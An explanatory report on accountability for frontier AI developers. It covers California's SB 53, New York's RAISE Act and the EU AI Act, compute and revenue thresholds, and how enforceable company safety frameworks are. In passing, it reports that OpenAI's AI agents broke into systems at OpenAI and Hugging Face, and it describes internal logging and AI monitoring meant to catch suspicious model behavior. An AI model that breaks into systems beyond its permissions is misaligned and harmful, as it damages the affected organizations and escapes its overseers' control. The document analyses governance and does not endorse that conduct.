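# Accountability mechanisms in frontier AI governance: who can enforce what, and how

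## What accountability requires and who can demand it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Only a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build such models. A developer is accountable when it must explain its conduct to another party that can question it and impose consequences. That party may be a regulator, a court, a state's attorney general (its chief law officer) or the company's own board.

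Most of the law on frontier AI accountability is recent. In May 2024, twenty leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were voluntary. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, places them among the lightest arrangements it examined. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of the most advanced models on August 2, 2026. The US Congress has passed no comparable law.

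In the findings that open SB 53, the legislators name large harms such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the statute).

### What counts as accountability

The definition above comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University. Bovens wanted to know whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable to anyone, but found that people used the word too loosely. It could mean transparency, fairness, efficiency or good government generally, until it resembled "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions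 and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagree about whether that last element belongs in the definition. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction separates an actor who answers to a forum from one who merely supplies information, so a forum that never needs to use its power still counts. He also prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because some forums get results without formal power to punish. An ombudsman can often secure redress by persuasion, and an audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to act. By the same reasoning, an outside researcher who finds a flaw in a model can be part of an accountability arrangement, provided somebody with power is listening.

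Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in the AI debate in *Who Can Say No?*. They want companies to keep a record of each consequential decision, but concede that this gives only "answerability". They write that "the name is decoration" if the explanation can never lead to a correction or a penalty.

Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, but a published report does not qualify as accountability merely because it could attract bad publicity. The actor must also be under an obligation to explain itself to a particular forum. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. If the developer publishes it by choice, for anyone who wants to read it, that is transparency. In California the same document can be a form of accountability, because it can discharge a duty under SB 53 and the attorney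 general can sue a large developer over a materially false statement in it about catastrophic risk.

Accountability in this sense comes after the fact, which is a problem when the harm could be mass death, because no penalty can repair that. Bovens replies that actors anticipate judgment and adjust their conduct beforehand. For a company, this is plausible only where detection is likely and the consequence is large enough to notice. Bovens also counts a veto as a consequence, so a forum that can block a decision fits the definition too. Rosenbacke and colleagues put more weight on the power to block, arguing that control over irreversible decisions exists only if someone can intervene before the point of no return.

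Bovens was writing about public bodies, and one part of his account does not apply to companies. A minister answers to parliament because parliament delegated the minister's powers. Nobody delegated the building of frontier models to OpenAI or Anthropic, so the public has no delegated power to take back, and any obligation to answer to outsiders must have another source. The rest of Bovens's definition transfers well enough. *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI agents, still starts from that definition and cites Wieringa's 2020 adaptation, in which several actors, such as developers and users, answer to several forums, including regulators.

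### Five questions

Bovens sorts accountability relations by asking to whom the actor answers, who the actor is, what conduct is at issue, and why the actor answers at all. Frontier AI needs a finer cut of "to whom". In California the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives developers' incident reports, but only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The body that hears the account, the body that can test it and the body that can act on it may all be different. Separating them gives five questions to put to any arrangement:

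1. Whom does the rule cover? It binds a company only if the company and its model fall within the rule's definitions.
2. What does the developer owe? This could be a document, a report by a deadline, a safety measure or ordinary care.
3. Who can find out? Someone outside the team responsible has to learn what happened, whether from the company, an employee or an independent researcher.
4. Who can check? Receiving a statement is one thing, and testing it against the model, the logs or the people involved is another.
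5. Who can punish? Someone has to be able to make a bad answer costly, or to block the decision.

If one answer is missing, the others can become ineffective. For example, an attorney general's power to sue over false statements is of little use if nobody can show that a statement was false.

Answering the first question requires deciding whether to hold the organization or individuals within it accountable. So many people contribute to decisions in a large organization that outsiders cannot tell who did what, a difficulty that Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding accountable the organization as a whole, the person at the top, every member, or each individual according to their part. SB 53 takes the first approach and penalizes the developer. The state therefore does not have to establish who approved a release, but a manager who overruled a warning may face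 no consequences.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would attach a named person to every consequential decision and record any challenge before the decision takes effect. They respond to the worry about scapegoating by saying that the name is meant to keep committees from obscuring who is responsible, and that a review should judge the decision on what its owner knew, so that a reasonable choice with a bad outcome is "defended by its record". Bovens also considers individual accountability the fairest of the four strategies, since each person answers for their own contribution. But it is much harder for outsiders to use, because the evidence about who contributed what is inside the company.

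### Promises, statutes and general law

Bovens's last question is why a company answers at all. A frontier developer's obligation can come from a voluntary commitment, a statutory duty or a general legal duty.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes about its own conduct. Examples include the Seoul commitments and, where no law requires them, company frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The company interprets the promise and can usually amend it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses several kinds of AI governance, rates accountability under such commitments as failing: companies report on themselves, nobody outside verifies the reports, and no outside body can impose consequences. When OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable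 than people, no accountability mechanism was triggered. The rating is fair for a promise on its own, but a public promise can still have legal effects, since a company that misdescribes its own practices may break laws against deception.

A legislature creates a statutory duty when it requires a defined class of companies to do something, and it normally also specifies who may enforce that duty. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all impose such duties on AI developers. Companies cannot amend these duties, but the duties apply only to the companies and conduct that the statute describes.

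Everyone has general legal duties to take reasonable care, keep contracts and not deceive customers. These duties apply to AI developers regardless of their size or computing power. But very little of this law was written with AI models in mind, so courts have to work out how it applies, often after someone has been harmed. SB 53 expressly adds its obligations to those under other law, so a developer that has filed every document the statute requires can still face a negligence claim.

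A practical way to tell the three kinds of obligation apart is by what a company would have to do to escape each one. It can often drop a commitment by posting a new version of a document. To escape a statute, it must persuade legislators or a court, or stay outside the statute's definitions. It cannot escape general duties, although it can argue that they do not apply to the case at hand.

Obligations also move between these categories. California's legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, found the reporting uneven, and made it compulsory for large developers. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission issue a decision that makes binding the commitments a developer offers during a formal dialogue about systemic risk.

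### Why outsiders depend on the developer

Training a model means adjusting a vast number of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model performs well across a broad range of data. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Nobody can tell what a model can do by inspecting its weights, so someone has to run the model and test it. Unless the developer releases the weights for download, it controls access to them, as well as to its internal test results and its records of how staff use the model.

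Once a company releases a model, other evidence about it starts to accumulate, such as user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and competitors' attention (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). Internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, produces none of this evidence. The stakes may also be higher, because internal versions often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions, such as the ability to change experimental code or start training runs. As a result, Kwon and Casper write, "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". Regulators of other dangerous industries have solved this problem. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

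Frontier AI law has slightly widened the group that can demand an account from developers. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the developers choose the assessments and write the summaries themselves.

California accepted some of this dependence on purpose. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and pairs that trust with government power to verify their claims. Kwon and Casper, however, find no independent verification mechanism in the statute, and its text supports them. SB 53 requires disclosures, protects employees who report dangers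 and punishes false statements, but it gives no state body a right to inspect a model. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California will need to strengthen its means of evaluation.

A developer may also not know enough about its own systems to report a problem. In one incident, OpenAI's AI agents compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized network traffic in May 2026 but learned its wider significance only from an audit in July. A duty to report what the company knew would therefore have produced little information in June.

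### The authorities

Six kinds of authority can make demands of a frontier developer. In the table, a civil penalty is money a court orders a company to pay the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it.

| Authority | Source of its power | Strongest tool |
|---|---|---|
| Company boards | Company law and the company's own charter | Halting a project or dismissing the chief executive |
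| State attorneys general | State frontier AI laws and consumer protection laws | Lawsuits for civil penalties and injunctions |
| State agencies | State frontier AI laws | Binding rules, in New York from January 2027 |
| AI Office (European Commission) | EU AI Act | Withdrawal or recall of a model, with fines behind it |
| US Commerce Department | Export control law | Barring exports of chips or models |
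| Courts | Constitutions and statutes | Injunctions and awards of damages |

The states divide administration and enforcement differently. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that will enforce the RAISE Act, write rules and fund itself through fees on developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The state's attorney general will also enforce some duties. In Illinois, an emergency management agency administers the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but only the attorney general can bring a case over a violation (Latham & Watkins, 2026). California's law is the only one of the three in force until January.

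The AI Office comes closest to answering the last three of the five questions by itself. The European Commission (2026) lists among its powers requesting information, accessing a model for evaluation, requiring risk mitigation and imposing fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It says it prefers to start with informal technical dialogue with developers and use the formal powers if that fails. Such dialogue still counts as accountability under Bovens's test, because the developer knows that the formal powers can follow.

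Rosenbacke and colleagues write that for most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". This is accurate for independent evaluators, but governments can do more. The Commission can now seek a model's withdrawal, and CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, the US government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. But both tools mainly affect who may obtain a model. A company's management and board still have the clearest authority to halt a training run or the company's own use of an unreleased model.

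## Finding out whether a rule covers a developer and its model

A frontier AI law can apply to a company without applying to every model the company builds, so anyone who wants to use the law has to check that it covers both the company and the model. Coverage depends on how much computation went into training the model, how much the company earns, where it operates and whether it has released the model or only uses it internally.

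### Training compute

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that score well. An update can therefore take a model over the threshold after its release. The statute does not adjust the count for numerical precision, so operations in coarser, faster arithmetic count in full.

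New York's RAISE Act originally set a minimum training compute cost of $100 million and also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Illinois also uses California's threshold, as does a bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives.

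The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it, considering factors such as the number of users. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold or after learning that it will.

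When a developer has not published its compute, a common rule of thumb gives an estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a model processes. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training procedure calculates how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count.

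Suppose a model has 400 billion active parameters and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25

The model falls in the EU category but not California's. If the developer then spends another 3 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, the total reaches 1.02 × 10^26 and California's law covers the model too. By the same formula, the extra compute equals training on another 12.5 trillion tokens.

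An outsider should not rely much on a result that close to the threshold, because the rule of thumb is not accurate to 2%. It also fits reinforcement learning poorly, since the model generates a lot of text there as well as learning from it. SB 53 does not prescribe an estimation method.

Someone who knows about the hardware can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the training time. For example, an Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 25,000 of them would take about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. But in a close case the developer's own records are the only reliable evidence, and SB 53 does not require the developer to publish its training compute. The transparency report it must issue with a new frontier model covers such things as the release date, supported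 languages and intended uses.

### Revenue

In California, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained a model above the compute threshold, or has started a training run that it intends to exceed the threshold. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include a parent company, so the revenue of Google DeepMind's parent counts toward its total. The test includes revenue earned outside California and from businesses other than AI.

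Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against staff who report dangers. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments and run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The law's civil penalties also apply only to large developers, which widens the difference. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under SB 53. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue would be in this position, however capable its model. So would a company in its first year of high sales, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. The EU's systemic-risk category has no revenue test, so neither company would be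 exempt from it on that basis.

### Place

SB 53 has no location test. Its definition of a frontier developer covers any "person" who trains a large enough model, which can include a laboratory in Beijing. Enforcement against a foreign developer is less certain, because a California court would need jurisdiction over the company, and a developer with no staff, customers or assets in the United States could probably ignore a judgment.

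The EU AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU whom the AI Office can contact.

A proposed California ballot initiative was narrower. It would have covered only companies that conduct substantial AI research and development in the state, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature. It would not have covered a foreign developer with millions of Californian users but no laboratory in the state.

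SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal government body.

### Release and internal use

Some duties under California's SB 53 begin when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Supplying a model to a few business customers is enough, even without a public release. Giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count, so a developer can send it to outside testers without first publishing a transparency report.

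Because the definition includes copying and modification, publishing a model's weights for anyone to download also counts as deployment. SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. The EU Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

Responsibility for an open-weight model is harder to assign after somebody else has modified it. Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with a thousandth as much compute. The result is still a frontier model under California's SB 53, because the original run counts toward the total. But a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, enough compute on the model to meet the threshold itself. On the most natural reading, the startup is not covered. The original developer remains covered, but it may know nothing about the new version. If the startup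 has removed the model's safeguards, SB 53 may not require anyone to report what happens next.

A company that never releases its model still has duties in California. A large developer's framework must address internal use, and developers must report critical safety incidents whether or not the model is public. It is less clear whether they must report an incident partway through training, because the company is already a frontier developer but training may not yet have used 10^26 operations. The EU Act generally applies once a developer places a model on the market, so it is harder to apply to a model kept inside the company.

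### Claude models below California's line

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's training runs on December 4, 2026 (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's figure apparently does too, according to a LessWrong post that cites a clarification on social media (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). If the figure is measured as the statute requires, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under California law.

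Anthropic could still be a frontier developer. A company qualifies if it "has trained" a single model above the line, and the definition sets no time limit. Kaplan's word "most" allows for such a model. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same LessWrong discussion, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations without contradicting Kaplan's statement, but this is a guess. If at least one Anthropic model did, SB 53 treats the company's smaller models as follows.

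| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Does it reach a model under 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | No |
| Publish a transparency report at release | All frontier developers | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No, only encouraged |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | No |
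| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Only if the statement also concerns a frontier model |
| Refrain from retaliating against staff who report dangers | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Large frontier developers | Yes |

The last two duties still apply to smaller models because the legislature put them in a separate chapter that refers to foundation models, a category with no compute threshold. An Anthropic employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents would therefore be legally protected if they reported a catastrophic danger from a smaller Claude model to the attorney general, even though Anthropic would not have to report an incident involving that model. A company that has never trained a model above the compute threshold for frontier models is not a frontier developer, so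 even these two duties do not apply to it.

A company may choose to include smaller models in its framework. Since a large developer can be penalized for failing to comply with its own framework, the attorney general could argue that the company's commitments on smaller models are enforceable. The company would reply that the statute requires a framework only for frontier models.

The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations covers more of these models. A Claude model trained with, say, 6 × 10^25 operations would fall into the systemic-risk category. But Anthropic reportedly used "considerably less" than 10^26 in many cases, and it is not clear how many of its models exceed 10^25.

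Developers don't have to report every serious event involving a model above California's compute threshold. SB 53 has a separate threshold for reporting, which depends mostly on the harm caused. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state concluded that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

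### Compute and the alternatives

One large advantage of compute as a trigger is that a developer can know before training starts whether a law will apply, because it plans its training runs in advance, whereas a capability test has to wait until there is a model.

The weakness of a compute threshold is that the connection between compute and capability keeps changing. The US government first used the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. According to the Center for Data Innovation, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. The center also cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be unremarkable by then, so a fixed threshold can become too broad. It can also become too narrow, because developers are learning to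 do more with less compute and some of the most capable models may stay below it.

Distillation makes the second problem worse. SB 53 counts compute that a developer adds to an existing model, but its text does not mention the compute used to train a larger "teacher" model. A distilled model could inherit much of its teacher's ability and still fall below the threshold. New York's original wording would have closed this gap. Compute that a model uses after training to reason about a question does not count either, though it can considerably improve the answers.

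Training measures can track a model's ability only loosely. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Yet their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. California's compute count is better than a pretraining measure because it includes reinforcement learning, but it still records only how much compute a developer used, not how well the developer used it.

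Outsiders also struggle to check how much compute a developer used. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, but after Kaplan's disclosure considered that it might have taken a quarter of that. California's law would cover the models under the first estimate but not the second.

Revenue is easier to verify, since companies keep accounts and auditors check them. But it mainly shows whether a company can afford to comply, and is a poor measure of whether its model is dangerous. It works better as California uses it, to decide who bears the heavier duties, than it would as the only test. A spending test would cover well-funded laboratories with no sales. The ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, listed $1 billion in capital raised for AI development and $500 million in annual AI research spending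 among its measures of scale. But a diversified company has some freedom in deciding what to label as AI research, and a threshold based on the cost of a training run becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper.

Capability is the criterion closest to what these laws are about. The initiative would have added a capability threshold set by a new state commission. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Someone then has to choose the tests, run them and handle disputes with developers over the results. Until that is done, nobody knows whether the law applies, and a regulator may need access to the model to find out but have no right to that access unless the law applies.

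Lowering the compute threshold would be simpler, but it would also cover smaller companies. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, for setting the threshold at 10^25. He argued that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection is fair against a compute test alone, but much weaker against a low compute threshold combined with a revenue floor, which would cover most of a large developer's leading models and exempt a startup that trained something similar.

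The EU's arrangement seems the best of those in force. Compute gives an early and fairly predictable answer about whether a model is covered, and both the developer and the Commission can then correct that answer based on the model's capabilities. The Commission can also amend the compute threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

California has no official with comparable powers. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final text, only the legislature can change the definitions, though the Department of Technology must recommend any changes each year, starting by January 1, 2027. The governor's November 2026 proposals include baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading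 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). For now, though, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the definition of a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities.

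## Making a company's own safety promises binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to have a safety framework that addresses ten listed subjects, but it lets the company choose the level of danger at which it will stop and the safeguards it will use. What California can enforce therefore depends on what each company has promised and how easily it can withdraw the promise.

### What the frameworks promise

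Company frameworks consist mostly of promises to apply certain safeguards if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. The level of ability that triggers a promise is called a capability threshold. The signatories of the Seoul commitments pledged to publish such frameworks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves.

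Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. For these models, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its existing protections, which include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content) and rewards for people who find ways around them.

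Another threshold covers AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal pace, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic would then log all critical development activity, have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior, do ambitious security research, and publish risk reports that an outside expert reviews.

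Anthropic separately recommends what the whole industry should do at each threshold. Once AI automates research, for instance, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Models rated "High" need safeguards before release, and those rated "Critical" also need them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold because of this finding and the Hugging Face break-in,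 according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also said it would revise the framework.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches one, staff must make a reasoned case that the risk is acceptable before a public release. Like Anthropic, Google treats some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they achieve much less if competitors do not adopt them.

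In each case the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's August risk report with access to confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed the threshold for automated research. METR calculated that the private report's figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal pace, against a threshold of 2 (Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Most of the relevant METR researchers leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it. A different conclusion would not have automatically triggered the policy's requirements, which depend on Anthropic's own determination.

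### A promise that Anthropic replaced

Anthropic's safety policy used to be stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) ruled out training or releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. For a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development, it also required, at minimum, security that would stop a hostile state from stealing the weights.

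Anthropic replaced this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The current text lists security against leading states among its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to explore ways to achieve it through "moonshot" research projects.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had not acted as it had hoped. Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND calls the highest level of security "currently not possible". In the new policy, Anthropic adds that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough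 to satisfy easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

Admitting that a promise is unrealistic is better than redefining it until it means nothing. Still, the revision soon had practical consequences. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research, Zinner reports. A similar finding about a model would have required protection against theft by states under the 2025 policy, but under the 2026 policy it leads to logging, research, testing and reports. The two thresholds are not identical, since the old one concerned what a particular model could do, while Anthropic based its November finding on what it expects from future models.

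Anthropic has since gone further than its policy requires. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy commits the company to delay only in limited cases, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor or when all of them have strong safeguards. In other cases, Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider pausing". Amodei calls the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), so it can presumably reverse them on its own.

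### Who inside the company can block a decision

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually find out afterwards. The Trust's five trustees have no financial interest in the company, and its special class of stock lets it elect and remove some of the directors (Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*).

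| Body | What it can block | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Training or releasing a model | Is a member of staff |
| Anthropic's board | Changes to the policy | Usually receives risk reports after management has approved them |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The choice of outside reviewers, and some risk reports | Can only advise on changes to the policy |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The release of any model | Depends on staff to tell it about problems |

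The Trust has a veto in one important case. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models would pose the danger anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so management initially decides whether the Trust's approval is required.

Otherwise the Trust's strongest tool is to replace directors, who can then replace the chief executive, but this is slow compared with a release decision. The trustees are also entitled to advance notice of certain major board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). A critical post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, points out that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. It also quotes lawyers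 who list the company and certain groups of long-term stockholders, but not the public, as able to enforce the Trust agreement.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and senior management decides, with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee. Google DeepMind's internal review councils answer to Google's management, and no outside trust or foundation elects the directors of its parent company.

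### Complying with a published framework

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. If it breaks the framework, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For example, a company's framework might promise that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If the company releases a model without that test, the attorney general only has to show that it broke the promise, not that the model is dangerous or has hurt anybody.

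Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy page that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Today, a company that missed a deadline in its statutory framework would break California law, though the penalty depends on severity and would probably be small for a three-day delay.

It matters which document the law covers, because a company can put its more ambitious promises in one that it does not regard as enforceable. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary (Anthropic). OpenAI similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI (2026)).

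The attorney general could challenge this separation. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that description. Anthropic would answer that the law asks for one framework covering ten subjects, and that it has published one. Anthropic's reading seems better, but if a compliance framework incorporates parts of the voluntary policy, those parts become enforceable.

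### False statements

The prohibition on false statements is harder to avoid by using two documents, because it can apply to a voluntary policy, a system card or an interview. It covers false or materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages that risk. A large developer also may not misstate its compliance with its framework.

A company has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer says that it logs all critical development work, but the logs have large gaps. If its managers knew about the gaps, the defense fails. If they believed the logs were complete but had never checked, it probably fails too, because the belief was not reasonable. If they checked carefully and still missed the gaps, the defense should succeed.

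Promises about the future are harder to challenge. "We will log all critical work" does not become false merely because the company later changes its mind. The attorney general would have to show something like an intention not to keep the promise, or the lack of any reasonable basis for making it. Anthropic's current policy also contains many phrases such as "we aim to" and "we expect to", which are even harder to prove false.

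### Rewriting the framework

SB 53 allows a company to change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification, and no official can reject it.

A company that has promised outside testing could drop the promise if the tests would delay an important launch. It could delete the promise on March 1, release the model on March 2, and publish the new framework on March 31, explaining that its competitors do not wait for such tests. On a literal reading, it would have complied with the law, because it followed the framework in force on March 2 and published the change in time.

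The attorney general could argue that only a published framework counts, because the law requires the company to publish the framework it follows. Leaving the old text online during the release might also be a misleading statement about compliance. A framework must also explain how the company updates it, so a company that ignored its own procedure would have broken the old framework by changing it. But none of these arguments works against a company that follows its procedure and publishes the new text on March 1.

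However, if the company had released the untested model on February 27, deleting the promise on March 1 would not have undone the violation.

A framework may also let a company relax its own requirements. In 2025 OpenAI said it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. A company with a clause like this in its statutory framework could lower its safeguards without amending the framework.

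The 30-day rule does prevent companies from retreating in secret. Anthropic welcomed SB 53, saying the law ensured that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Its own history shows why this is useful. Anthropic once promised to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, then dropped the promise in March 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* notes that the company's version history page did not highlight the change, which readers had to find in a marked-up copy of the policy. A company that made a material change of that kind to its statutory framework would now have to publish a justification.

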